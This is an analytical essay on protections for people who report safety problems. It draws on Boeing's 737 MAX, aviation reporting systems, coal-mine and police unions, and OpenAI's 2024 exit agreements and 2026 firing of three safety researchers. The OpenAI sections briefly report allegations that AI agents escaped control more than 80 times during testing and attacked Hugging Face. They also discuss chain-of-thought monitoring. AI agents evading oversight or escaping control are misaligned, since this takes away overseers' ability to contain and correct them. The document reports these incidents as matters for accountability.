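After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without changes to MCAS, the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. By the time the FAA grounded the MAX, three days after the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. House Democrats released the FAA's estimate in December 2019, as Good Morning America reported.

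House investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records, interviewed Boeing and FAA employees, and heard from numerous whistleblowers. Democratic staff wrote the resulting report, which criticizes Boeing harshly. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the same events in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021). AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the auditors thought Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes. They blamed gaps in guidance and communication for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

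These accounts differ on how much Boeing deliberately hid, but both describe a regulator that did not know what it was approving. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, based on what two of its pilots had told the agency about MCAS. As in the hypothetical fraud case against an AI developer, the charge concerned the deception rather than the danger of the design.

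Whistleblowers also exposed problems with the response to the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee started an investigation after insiders began contacting its staff in April 2019. Its investigators concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was using these tests to decide whether the MAX could return to service. The investigators also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

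In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, prohibits managers from interfering with employees who do delegated work, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the auditors concluded that "much work remains".

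The pressure on Boeing's delegated staff may have continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against the company. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague doing delegated work to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague considered noncompliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

### Later warnings about quality

Several other insiders have accused Boeing or its suppliers of building aircraft badly, and regulators have confirmed some of their claims. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, complained that the plant was losing track of defective parts. In 2017 the FAA found that the plant could not account for at least 53 of them and ordered Boeing to act. Boeing denied his more serious claim that workers had deliberately fitted substandard parts to aircraft. Barnett left Boeing in 2017,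 and his retaliation case was still unresolved seven years later.

Joshua Dean was a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for the 737 MAX. He said he had warned managers in 2022 about wrongly drilled holes in a bulkhead that helps keep the cabin pressurized. Spirit fired him in April 2023, and Boeing and Spirit acknowledged the defect that August. This supported his account of the holes but did not settle whether Spirit had fired him for reporting them.

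Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage could shorten its safe life. Boeing rejected his claims and pointed to tests that it said had found no signs of fatigue. The FAA was investigating the claims when he testified and had not confirmed the danger.

All three worked closely with the parts or processes they criticized, but they were not necessarily right about everything. A quality inspector can more easily see that a hole is in the wrong place than tell whether an executive meant to hide it or whether an aircraft will fail in twenty years. The FAA could check some of the claims because it had the authority to enter the factory and count the parts.

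### Reporting a mistake or accusing an employer

Hooey, who directed ASRS, says it is not a whistleblowing system. It is meant to find out why something went wrong, much more than who was responsible. This works for a pilot who misreads a chart, because other pilots can learn from the mistake without knowing who made it. An accusation that a manufacturer has hidden a test result is useless once NASA has removed the manufacturer's name. Removing the reporter's name would also do little to protect them if only a few people had seen the result.

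The immunity would not transfer easily to AI. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licenses. AI researchers do not need a license, and they have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. The ASAP model fits them better because it also limits what the employer can do, though it applies only if the employer agrees to join.

AI developers would still benefit from no-blame reporting. An engineer who accidentally gives a model internet access during a test should be able to admit it quickly, and other developers should hear about it before they make the same mistake. An independent body could collect such reports, remove the names and send out warnings, much as NASA does for aviation.

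But an engineer's mistake is very different from a decision by executives to withhold a dangerous result or cut testing short. Staff who object to such a decision need to be able to name the company to an outside body that can demand the records and delay a release. The Boeing representative had formal authority to act for the regulator, but he still worked for Boeing, and his concerns stayed within the company.

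AI staff need both a no-blame system for reporting mistakes and an independent place to report their managers. The independent channel is more urgent because managers cannot provide it themselves, whereas those who want to hear about mistakes can start a no-blame system immediately.

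## Unions in coal mines and police forces

In some aviation programs, a union helps review employees' mistakes. Unions can do much more through collective bargaining. They can win the power to stop dangerous work and protect people who complain from being fired, but they can also make it harder to fire dangerous employees. In the United States, unionized coal mines have had fewer deaths than similar non-union mines, but violent misconduct by Florida sheriffs' deputies rose after the deputies gained the right to bargain.

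### Miners' rights

Coal miners have stronger legal rights over safety than most American workers. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, the Mine Safety and Health Administration must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year. Miners can choose a representative to accompany the inspector and attend the meetings before and after the inspection. If the representative is an employee, the company must pay them their usual wage for that time.

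The representative can also demand an immediate inspection, in writing, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaking a safety rule or that there is an imminent danger. MSHA gives the company a copy of the request but leaves out the names of the person who made it and of any miners it mentions. At a mine without a representative, any miner can make the request.

The act forbids retaliation against miners who complain to MSHA, the company or their representative. It covers complaints about an alleged danger, so a miner in Geary's position would not have to show that anyone had broken a law. Miners who lose their jobs have 60 days to complain to the Labor Department. Unless the department finds the complaint frivolous, it must seek an order that puts them back to work while the case continues. A similar rule would help AI researchers whose visas or unvested shares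 depend on their jobs.

None of these rights depends on having a union. Two or more miners can appoint anyone to represent them, including a union that the company has not accepted as their bargaining representative. But a union can train people to use these rights, and it can bargain for more. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) describes safety committees set up by the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union. The committees carry out their own inspections, accompany MSHA's inspectors and train other miners. In extreme cases, they can shut down a hazardous section of a mine. This power comes from the union's contract with an employers' association, not from the act.

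### Fewer deaths but more reported injuries

Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, compared injuries at 2,645 union and non-union underground mines between 1993 and 2010. She combined MSHA's injury records with Energy Department data on which mines had a union, and adjusted for hours worked and for each mine's size, age, productivity, location, mining method and recent safety record.

The results depended on how easy an injury is to hide. Morantz classed all deaths as traumatic, along with fractures, burns, amputations and similar injuries. These are usually visible and hard to dispute. The other injuries include some that develop gradually from repeated movements, and for these a doctor may have to take the miner's word.

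| Type of injury | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Fatal | 65% fewer |
| Traumatic, including fatal | 24% fewer |
| Nontraumatic | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |

The estimate for deaths is imprecise because it rests on only 353 deaths, 75 of them at union mines. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The difference in total injuries was no longer statistically significant when Morantz used more detailed, confidential data about the mines.

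She thinks the contrast reflects how miners report injuries. A company cannot easily hide a death, but a non-union miner with a sore back may say nothing for fear of reprisal. Some unions may also encourage exaggerated claims. Either would make union mines report more minor injuries without being more dangerous. Anyone judging the mines by total injuries would have concluded that unions made them slightly less safe, and several studies of the 1970s did find more injuries at union mines.

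Union mines may also differ from non-union mines in ways that Morantz could not measure. Most researchers who have considered the question think that workers at dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, in which case the true benefit is larger than her estimate. But she raises the opposite possibility, that the companies spending the least on safety are the best at keeping unions out. She knew of no study that confirmed this.

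One way to avoid the problem is to compare the same mine before and after it gains or loses a union. Among the 164 mines where this happened, deaths were still much lower with a union, but the reduction in traumatic injuries was small and not statistically significant. Morantz gives this test little weight because more than half of these mines had gone through a major disruption, such as a collapse in production or a new owner, around the same time.

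Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had 30% fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, but among the smaller half there was no clear reduction. Small mines may have too few people to run an active safety committee. The reduction in traumatic injuries also became clear only after 1998, decades after miners won their main legal rights. Morantz's preferred explanation is that the union needed years to train enough people to use those rights well. A new union of AI staff might face a similar delay.

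### Unions and inspections

Close union elections provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang used a regression discontinuity design, comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote with workplaces where it narrowly lost. Since a few votes could have changed the result, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The study covered 31,052 private workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009. It used enforcement records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most industries other than mining.

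Workplaces where the union won had about seven more inspections per 1,000 workplaces each year, compared with an average of 30 across the sample. The whole increase came from inspections prompted by complaints. When OSHA inspected, a union representative was an estimated 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspectors. Inspectors cited more violations, and weaker evidence suggests that penalties were higher. They were just as likely as before to find at least one violation per visit, so the additional complaints do not seem to have been frivolous.

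The design failed one of its checks because the number of elections changed abruptly at the 50% mark, which suggests that companies or unions sometimes influenced very close results. But Sojourner and Yang got similar findings when they left out the closest votes, and the two groups of workplaces had looked alike before the elections.

One study found that unions had no significant effect on injuries, but it used OSHA records, which omit most workplace deaths, so the result means little. A 2018 study by Li, Rohlin and Singleton used better accident data and also found no effect. Unions evidently bring inspectors in more often, but outside coal mining it is much less clear that this makes the work safer.

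### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a non-union coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) called it the worst US mining disaster in nearly four decades.

The state's governor appointed an independent panel under J. Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA. Its report, *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), concluded that Massey could have prevented the explosion. Poor ventilation had let explosive gas build up. The company had not spread enough crushed rock through the mine to stop coal dust from feeding an explosion, and the water sprays that should have put out a small ignition did not work properly.

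Examiners at the mine were supposed to check for hazards before and during each shift and record them. The panel found that they either did not record the hazards or recorded them and saw nothing done. *Massey coal responsible for 29 miner deaths says independent report*, in People's World, reports that the panel also described "persistent intimidation of workers". The World Socialist Web Site (2011) notes that the intimidation extended to foremen who raised safety concerns. A miner would normally take a complaint to his foreman, who had reason to fear passing it on.

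Federal inspectors already knew that the mine had serious problems. They spent 1,854 hours there in 2009, nearly twice as many as in 2007, and wrote 515 citations, according to PBS's *Report on Mine Disaster Blames Corporate Culture Overlooking Safety, Poor Government Oversight*. The panel criticized MSHA for failing to use all its powers. The inspectors also may not have seen the mine in its usual state. A jury later convicted the mine's security chief of lying to investigators about a practice of warning staff when inspectors arrived. A miner who trusted his legal protection could have accompanied an inspector and told him what had changed that morning.

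The investigators conducted more than 300 interviews, and many miners and supervisors spoke candidly. Eighteen company officials refused to testify, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. They included the chief executive, Don Blankenship, and the vice president responsible for safety. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

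The president of the mine workers' union said that "punishing workers for speaking up about safety at Upper Big Branch proved deadly," according to International Coal News. He had an interest in blaming the absence of a union, and unionized mines have had disasters too, such as the 2001 explosions that killed 13 miners in Alabama. Massey may also be the kind of company that Morantz worried about, one that neglects safety and keeps unions out.

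Still, miners at Upper Big Branch had the same rights under the act as union miners. They could ask for an inspection, and the law protected them if they complained. But they had no committee that could close a section of the mine, so a miner who wanted to stop the work had to risk his own job.

### Florida's sheriffs' deputies

In Florida, county sheriffs' deputies and city police officers do similar work. City police have been able to bargain collectively since the late 1960s, but most deputies could not do so until January 2003, when the Florida Supreme Court ruled that they had the right. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) used the ruling as a natural experiment. It compared the change in misconduct at 58 sheriffs' offices with the change at city departments, where the law had stayed the same. Anything that affected all Florida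 officers equally should have shown up in both groups.

The study used state misconduct records from 1996 to 2015 to identify incidents involving violence or the threat of it. Most were assaults, excessive force, domestic violence or sexual offenses, and in most cases the officer's own agency had already upheld the complaint. Before the ruling, the average sheriff's office had about one violent incident every two years. The study estimates that bargaining rights increased the number by about 40%, or one more incident every five years for a typical office with 210 officers.

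As with the miners' minor injuries, the increase could reflect better reporting. A unionized office might handle complaints more formally, so more of them would reach the state. But incidents also seem to have risen at offices that never signed a union contract, which had less reason to become more formal. Dharmapala and colleagues suggest that deputies there could still use their new rights as leverage. The increase at these offices was smaller and only borderline significant, so it doesn't rule out a change in reporting.

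In the version published in 2022, Dharmapala and colleagues found a similar effect when they counted only incidents involving officers hired before the ruling. This suggests that existing officers behaved worse, and that the offices had not simply started hiring more violent people.

Goncalves reached a different result in 2019 when he compared Florida agencies where officers had voted for a union with agencies where they had voted against one. He found only a small, statistically insignificant effect. Dharmapala and colleagues consider the two studies fairly consistent, since theirs is about the right to bargain, which can matter even where officers do not unionize. But it would be unwise to assume that police unions elsewhere increase violence by anything like 40%.

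### How a contract can shield misconduct

In theory, collective bargaining could reduce police misconduct, because unions tend to raise pay and well-paid officers have more to lose if they are caught. However, many police contracts also make misconduct harder to investigate and punish. A contract may let officers delay questioning, have old complaints removed from their files, or appeal to an arbitrator who can overturn a dismissal. Officers who expect to keep their jobs whatever they do have less reason to avoid misconduct.

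Florida grants some of these protections by law. Investigators must give an officer all the witness statements, recordings and other evidence before they interview him. This helps an innocent officer answer the accusation, but it also helps a guilty one invent a story that fits the evidence. Because the law already provides so much protection, Dharmapala and colleagues would have expected bargaining to have only a weak effect.

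People who encounter the police have little say in police union contracts. Unions and governments typically negotiate them out of public view, the law professor Stephen Rushin has observed, according to a review of the research in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

Strong job protection has value. A deputy who faces a false accusation needs a fair hearing, and so does an AI researcher whose employer accuses her of leaking secrets. A contract that allowed dismissal only for just cause might have saved Geary's job, but it would also make it harder to fire an engineer who had falsified a safety test.

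### Whose risk a union represents

The miners' union and the police unions were both doing their job of looking after their members. Miners die when the ventilation fails, so their union has every reason to want an inspector to find the problem. The danger in the mine came mainly from management's decisions, and outside scrutiny threatened the company. In the sheriff's office, the danger came from union members. Deputies are not hurt when one of them beats a suspect, but they may be hurt by the investigation that follows.

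Workers' safety can conflict with that of their neighbors. A factory can keep toxic waste out of the environment by treating or recycling it on site, but its workers then have to handle it. Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, studied close union elections at US facilities and found that unionization reduced the combined amount of waste that facilities recycled, treated or used for energy on site. This is what one would expect if unions put their members' safety first, but it does not show that the neighbors were worse off, since a factory could have produced less waste or sent it elsewhere.

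AI researchers fall somewhere between the miners and the deputies in how much danger they face themselves. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, the researchers who built it could die too. But their risk would be about the same as anyone else's, whereas a badly ventilated mine endangers miners far more than the public. Other harms, such as fraud committed with the help of AI, may not affect researchers at all. Staff sometimes organize for the sake of outsiders, as in the union campaign at Google DeepMind over military use of its technology, but conscience has to motivate them more than fear for their own lives.

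Researchers also stand to gain much more than the public if their company does well. Suppose a researcher holds $4 million in shares, and delaying a launch to repeat a safety test would cut their value by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000, while the benefit would be spread across the whole world. Miners can lose pay when part of a mine closes, but their hourly wages do not rise with the company's value.

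Equity can also make people more cautious, because a disaster could leave their shares worthless. Employees who have already sold enough shares to live on can better afford to lose their jobs. The pressure to keep quiet is probably strongest for people who still have most of their wealth in the company, particularly just before a large block of shares vests.

A union at an AI developer could therefore win better pay and stronger protection against dismissal without making the company's models any safer. To help the public, it would need to bargain for something like the miners' safety committees. Committee members could see test results, speak to outside evaluators without a manager present, and stop a dangerous experiment until someone had reviewed it. The contract should be public and should not obstruct investigations of employees who may have falsified a test. A developer might refuse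 to negotiate over any of this, and it is unclear how much of it US labor law would require the developer to negotiate.

The committee would also need an outside body to call. AI staff have no equivalent of the federal inspector, who can order people out of a mine. The inspector must also be willing to use that power, as Upper Big Branch showed.

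## OpenAI: the exit agreements of 2024 and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI staff have no inspector or safety committee to turn to, so they depend heavily on what the company lets them say. In 2024 the written limits included exit terms under which departing employees could lose their shares if they ever criticized OpenAI. The company dropped these terms soon after the press published them. In 2026 it fired three safety researchers after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny it, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that could show who is right.

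### Shares in exchange for silence

In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about exit terms that the news site Vox had revealed in May. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), OpenAI routinely made employees promise never to criticize it, and those who left and broke the promise would lose all their vested equity. Departing employees normally lose unvested shares, but OpenAI was threatening to take back shares they had already earned.

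Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He said he had given up equity to stay free to criticize OpenAI.

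Most people in his position had good reason to sign. Those with no complaint gave up nothing they cared about at the time, while those with a complaint would have had to forgo money to keep the right to voice it. Whistleblowers later alleged that employees also had to keep the terms confidential. If so, people who had signed could not warn their colleagues about the terms they would face when leaving.

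OpenAI sent a memo in May, within days of the Vox report, releasing former employees from the clauses. In July it told five senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former staff. No regulator had ordered these changes. Publicity was probably the main reason for them, reinforced by the company's need to recruit people who would eventually leave too.

### The complaint to the SEC

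On July 1, 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about the company's agreements. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from impeding reports to the agency, and alleged four violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
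- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The SEC penalized KBR for wording similar to that in the second alleged violation. The whistleblowers argued that enforcement was necessary despite OpenAI's reforms, because without it other AI companies would keep telling their staff to honor a "code of silence".

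Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint a month later. He asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether it had granted permission (Grassley, 2024). If nobody had asked, the clause might have made no difference, or it might have deterred employees from asking.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people had already asked AI companies for much broader freedom to speak than the SEC's rule protects. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. In their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They asked companies to commit to four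 things:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
- Staff and former staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would support open criticism, and let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

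Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The criticism is fair, although confidentiality agreements barred the signatories from disclosing many of the details a reader would want.

In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this. Warren and Trahan write that it changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out publicly and the press took an interest. By then, GPT-4 had been on the market for over a year. They observe that OpenAI's employees seemed to air their concerns publicly only after a product was out.

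The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because it would have to tolerate some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories agreed that staff should first use an internal or official channel, provided an adequate one existed. But someone has to decide whether that channel has failed. A researcher who has lost an argument with her managers may sincerely believe it has, even if they sincerely believe they listened and disagreed.

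### What the companies offer

OpenAI told the senators that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for concerns about AI safety and violations of law or company policy. Its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Its whistleblowing policy, under which reports go to the legal team, followed that October.

Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. The handbook's protections do little for someone whose severance agreement contradicts them. They also asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one. These answers would be more informative than another promise not to retaliate.

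Anthropic took a narrower approach in the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer responsible for it, or to a board member if the report concerned that officer. The company also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. These commitments were useful, but the reporting process covered breaches of the policy, so staff might not have been able to use it to report a danger the policy failed to anticipate.

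Neither company's 2024 arrangements gave staff the independent organization that the Right to Warn signatories had asked for. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to offer at least an anonymous internal channel. This requirement should also apply to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, given the scale of their models and revenue. The companies can still differ on who investigates a report and whether an employee who thinks the investigation was unfair can appeal to anyone outside management.

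### From a safety proposal to a leak investigation

The 2026 dispute began with a disagreement over how future AI models should reason. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it should not, and they used it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Letting models do more of their reasoning internally might make them more capable, but people would be able to read less of that reasoning.

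Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on preserving this kind of monitoring, with Jasmine Wang among their co-authors. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed what happened to them in an article that the Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In summer 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

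Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine the Hugging Face attack. A vice president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact for the investigation, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyze the agents' logs. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

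On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones.

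According to Balesni, the security team suspected that the leak had come from Greenblatt and wanted to read the messages the three had exchanged with him on Signal. It found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. About a week later, around October 1, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

On October 8, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and denied being the source for The Information. Each also described the reason OpenAI had given them:

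- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
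- Wang wrote that the reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says the IT department did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company generally keeps employment matters private and does not fire anyone for raising concerns. They also wrote that they had supported the three researchers' work and encouraged them to challenge ideas.

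OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Neither side disputes that talking to outside researchers was part of Korbak's job, that he used Signal to do it, or that Wang opened an email not meant for her. The two sides also agree on policy, at least in public. The researchers urged OpenAI to bring in outside assessors, as it had promised, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it was committed to both.

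They disagree about whether any of the three revealed something that should have stayed secret. In its public statements, OpenAI does not identify any document or fact that reached an outsider, or accuse the researchers of being The Information's source. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

OpenAI's explanation is least clear in Wang's case. She says the company fired her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but the spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true if the company objected to something she did with the email. Wang says she did not share the contents, and OpenAI has not said publicly what else it found.

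### Questions from Congress and California

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals on October 29. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13, but individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer, and no reply seems to have become public.

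The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If the report is accurate, the episode closely resembles the unheeded warning about MCAS at Boeing. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the same congressman in August.

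California has more power to get answers. On September 29, two or three days before the dismissals, the state subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The timing is not evidence of a connection, since the leak investigation had already begun.

On November 16 the state sued. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

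The suit is about how OpenAI tested its models, so the court may never consider why the company fired three employees. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Current staff who know about one of the 80 incidents can therefore report it to state officials who are already working on the case.

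None of the three researchers appears to have brought a legal claim by December 2026. That is weak evidence about who is right, because former employees can settle privately, and it can take months to find a lawyer and decide whether to sue.

### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the team responsible for keeping future, much more capable AI under human control. It was not clear at the time what they had supposedly leaked.

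Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which the blogger thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #8*. He wrote a memo criticizing OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The company reprimanded him for going to the board and later fired him for leaking. He says the supposed leak contained no confidential information, and that OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

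If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his case is stronger evidence of retaliation than Korbak's, because the company connected his dismissal to a report. But the account is his recollection of a private conversation. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed a November 2023 letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman. That may also have been a motive for dismissing him, and observers have no way to test whether it was.

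In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive in charge of product policy, reportedly accusing her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation false. She had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. An accusation like this is in one respect easier to investigate than a suspected leak, because an investigator can interview the named colleague.

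These cases alone do not establish whether the leak investigations were honest. Safety researchers handle sensitive results and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so an honest investigation would probably reach them often. A dishonest one probably would too, because they also criticize the company more often.

### How to tell a breach from a pretext

A company can use a real violation as a pretext. Suppose a hundred employees discuss work with outside friends on Signal, and the company fires only the two who have criticized its next model. Both broke the rule, but they were fired for their criticism. So proving that Korbak used an unapproved app would not settle the dispute. An investigator would also need to know how OpenAI treated everyone else who used one.

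The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak says that turning them on is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. In a hypothetical case, 200 people know about a secret model design and one of them leaks it. Fifty of them, including the leaker, use disappearing messages with outside researchers. Learning that someone is among the 50 raises the chance that they are the leaker from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, which still leaves a 98% chance that they are innocent. The deleted messages would have been the best evidence of whether there was a leak, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers can now use them to prove their case.

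OpenAI has legitimate reasons to say little. Publishing the evidence might reveal the design it was trying to protect, or expose colleagues who cooperated with the investigation. Its wish to protect model designs is not unusual. When Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff would get access to its systems similar to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

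The researchers feared that a new kind of design would make models impossible to monitor. An outside expert can hardly assess that danger without learning something about the design, and even knowing that a company is pursuing it could help a competitor. A company that bans all discussion of architecture with outsiders protects its trade secrets, but also prevents outsiders from checking one of the most important safety decisions it will make.

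An independent reviewer could see the evidence without publishing it. The reviewer would need the policies in force at the time, the records of what OpenAI had authorized, the results of the phone inspections, and the messages between the people who decided on the dismissals. With these, the reviewer could answer several questions that do not require revealing any secrets:

- Did any of the three share confidential information with someone who was not allowed to have it?
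- Had OpenAI told them clearly that what they did was forbidden?
- How had it treated other employees who did the same?
- Did the people who decided on the dismissals discuss the researchers' criticism of the company?

OpenAI says its policies are clear. The researchers say the company was still developing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni checked with his managers throughout. Dated copies of the policies and a few emails could show which account is more accurate.

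OpenAI's board could commission such a review, but it should not let the executives who made the decision choose the reviewer. Employees would also need a way to speak in confidence. When outside investigators examined Altman's conduct after the board tried to remove him in 2023, employees had no confidential way to give them information, according to Transformer. The aviation committees that review employees' mistakes offer a better model, because management does not decide alone.

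A court could do the same job. Judges routinely let the parties see trade secrets under orders that keep them from the public. OpenAI is already relying on the courts in another dispute over secrets, in which Apple sued it in July 2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets through employees OpenAI had hired. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, OpenAI objects that Apple monitored a former employee's personal messages without authorization after he had left. OpenAI's own conduct differs in that it asked its researchers to unlock their phones while they still worked there, but employees who fear for their jobs may not feel free to refuse.

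### What the remaining staff learn

Most people still at OpenAI will never see the investigation file. They know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety researchers lost their jobs, that at least one of them got no explanation in writing, and that the company considers its decision justified. An employee who wants to call METR about a worrying test has to decide whether to do so on that basis.

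If OpenAI is right that Korbak, Balesni and Wang each did something seriously wrong, a colleague who doesn't know what they did cannot be sure of avoiding it, so she may stop talking to outsiders even when the company would not object. If OpenAI instead fired them for their criticism, she would also be wise to stop. Which explanation is true matters a great deal to the three of them, but it makes little difference to her as long as she cannot find out.

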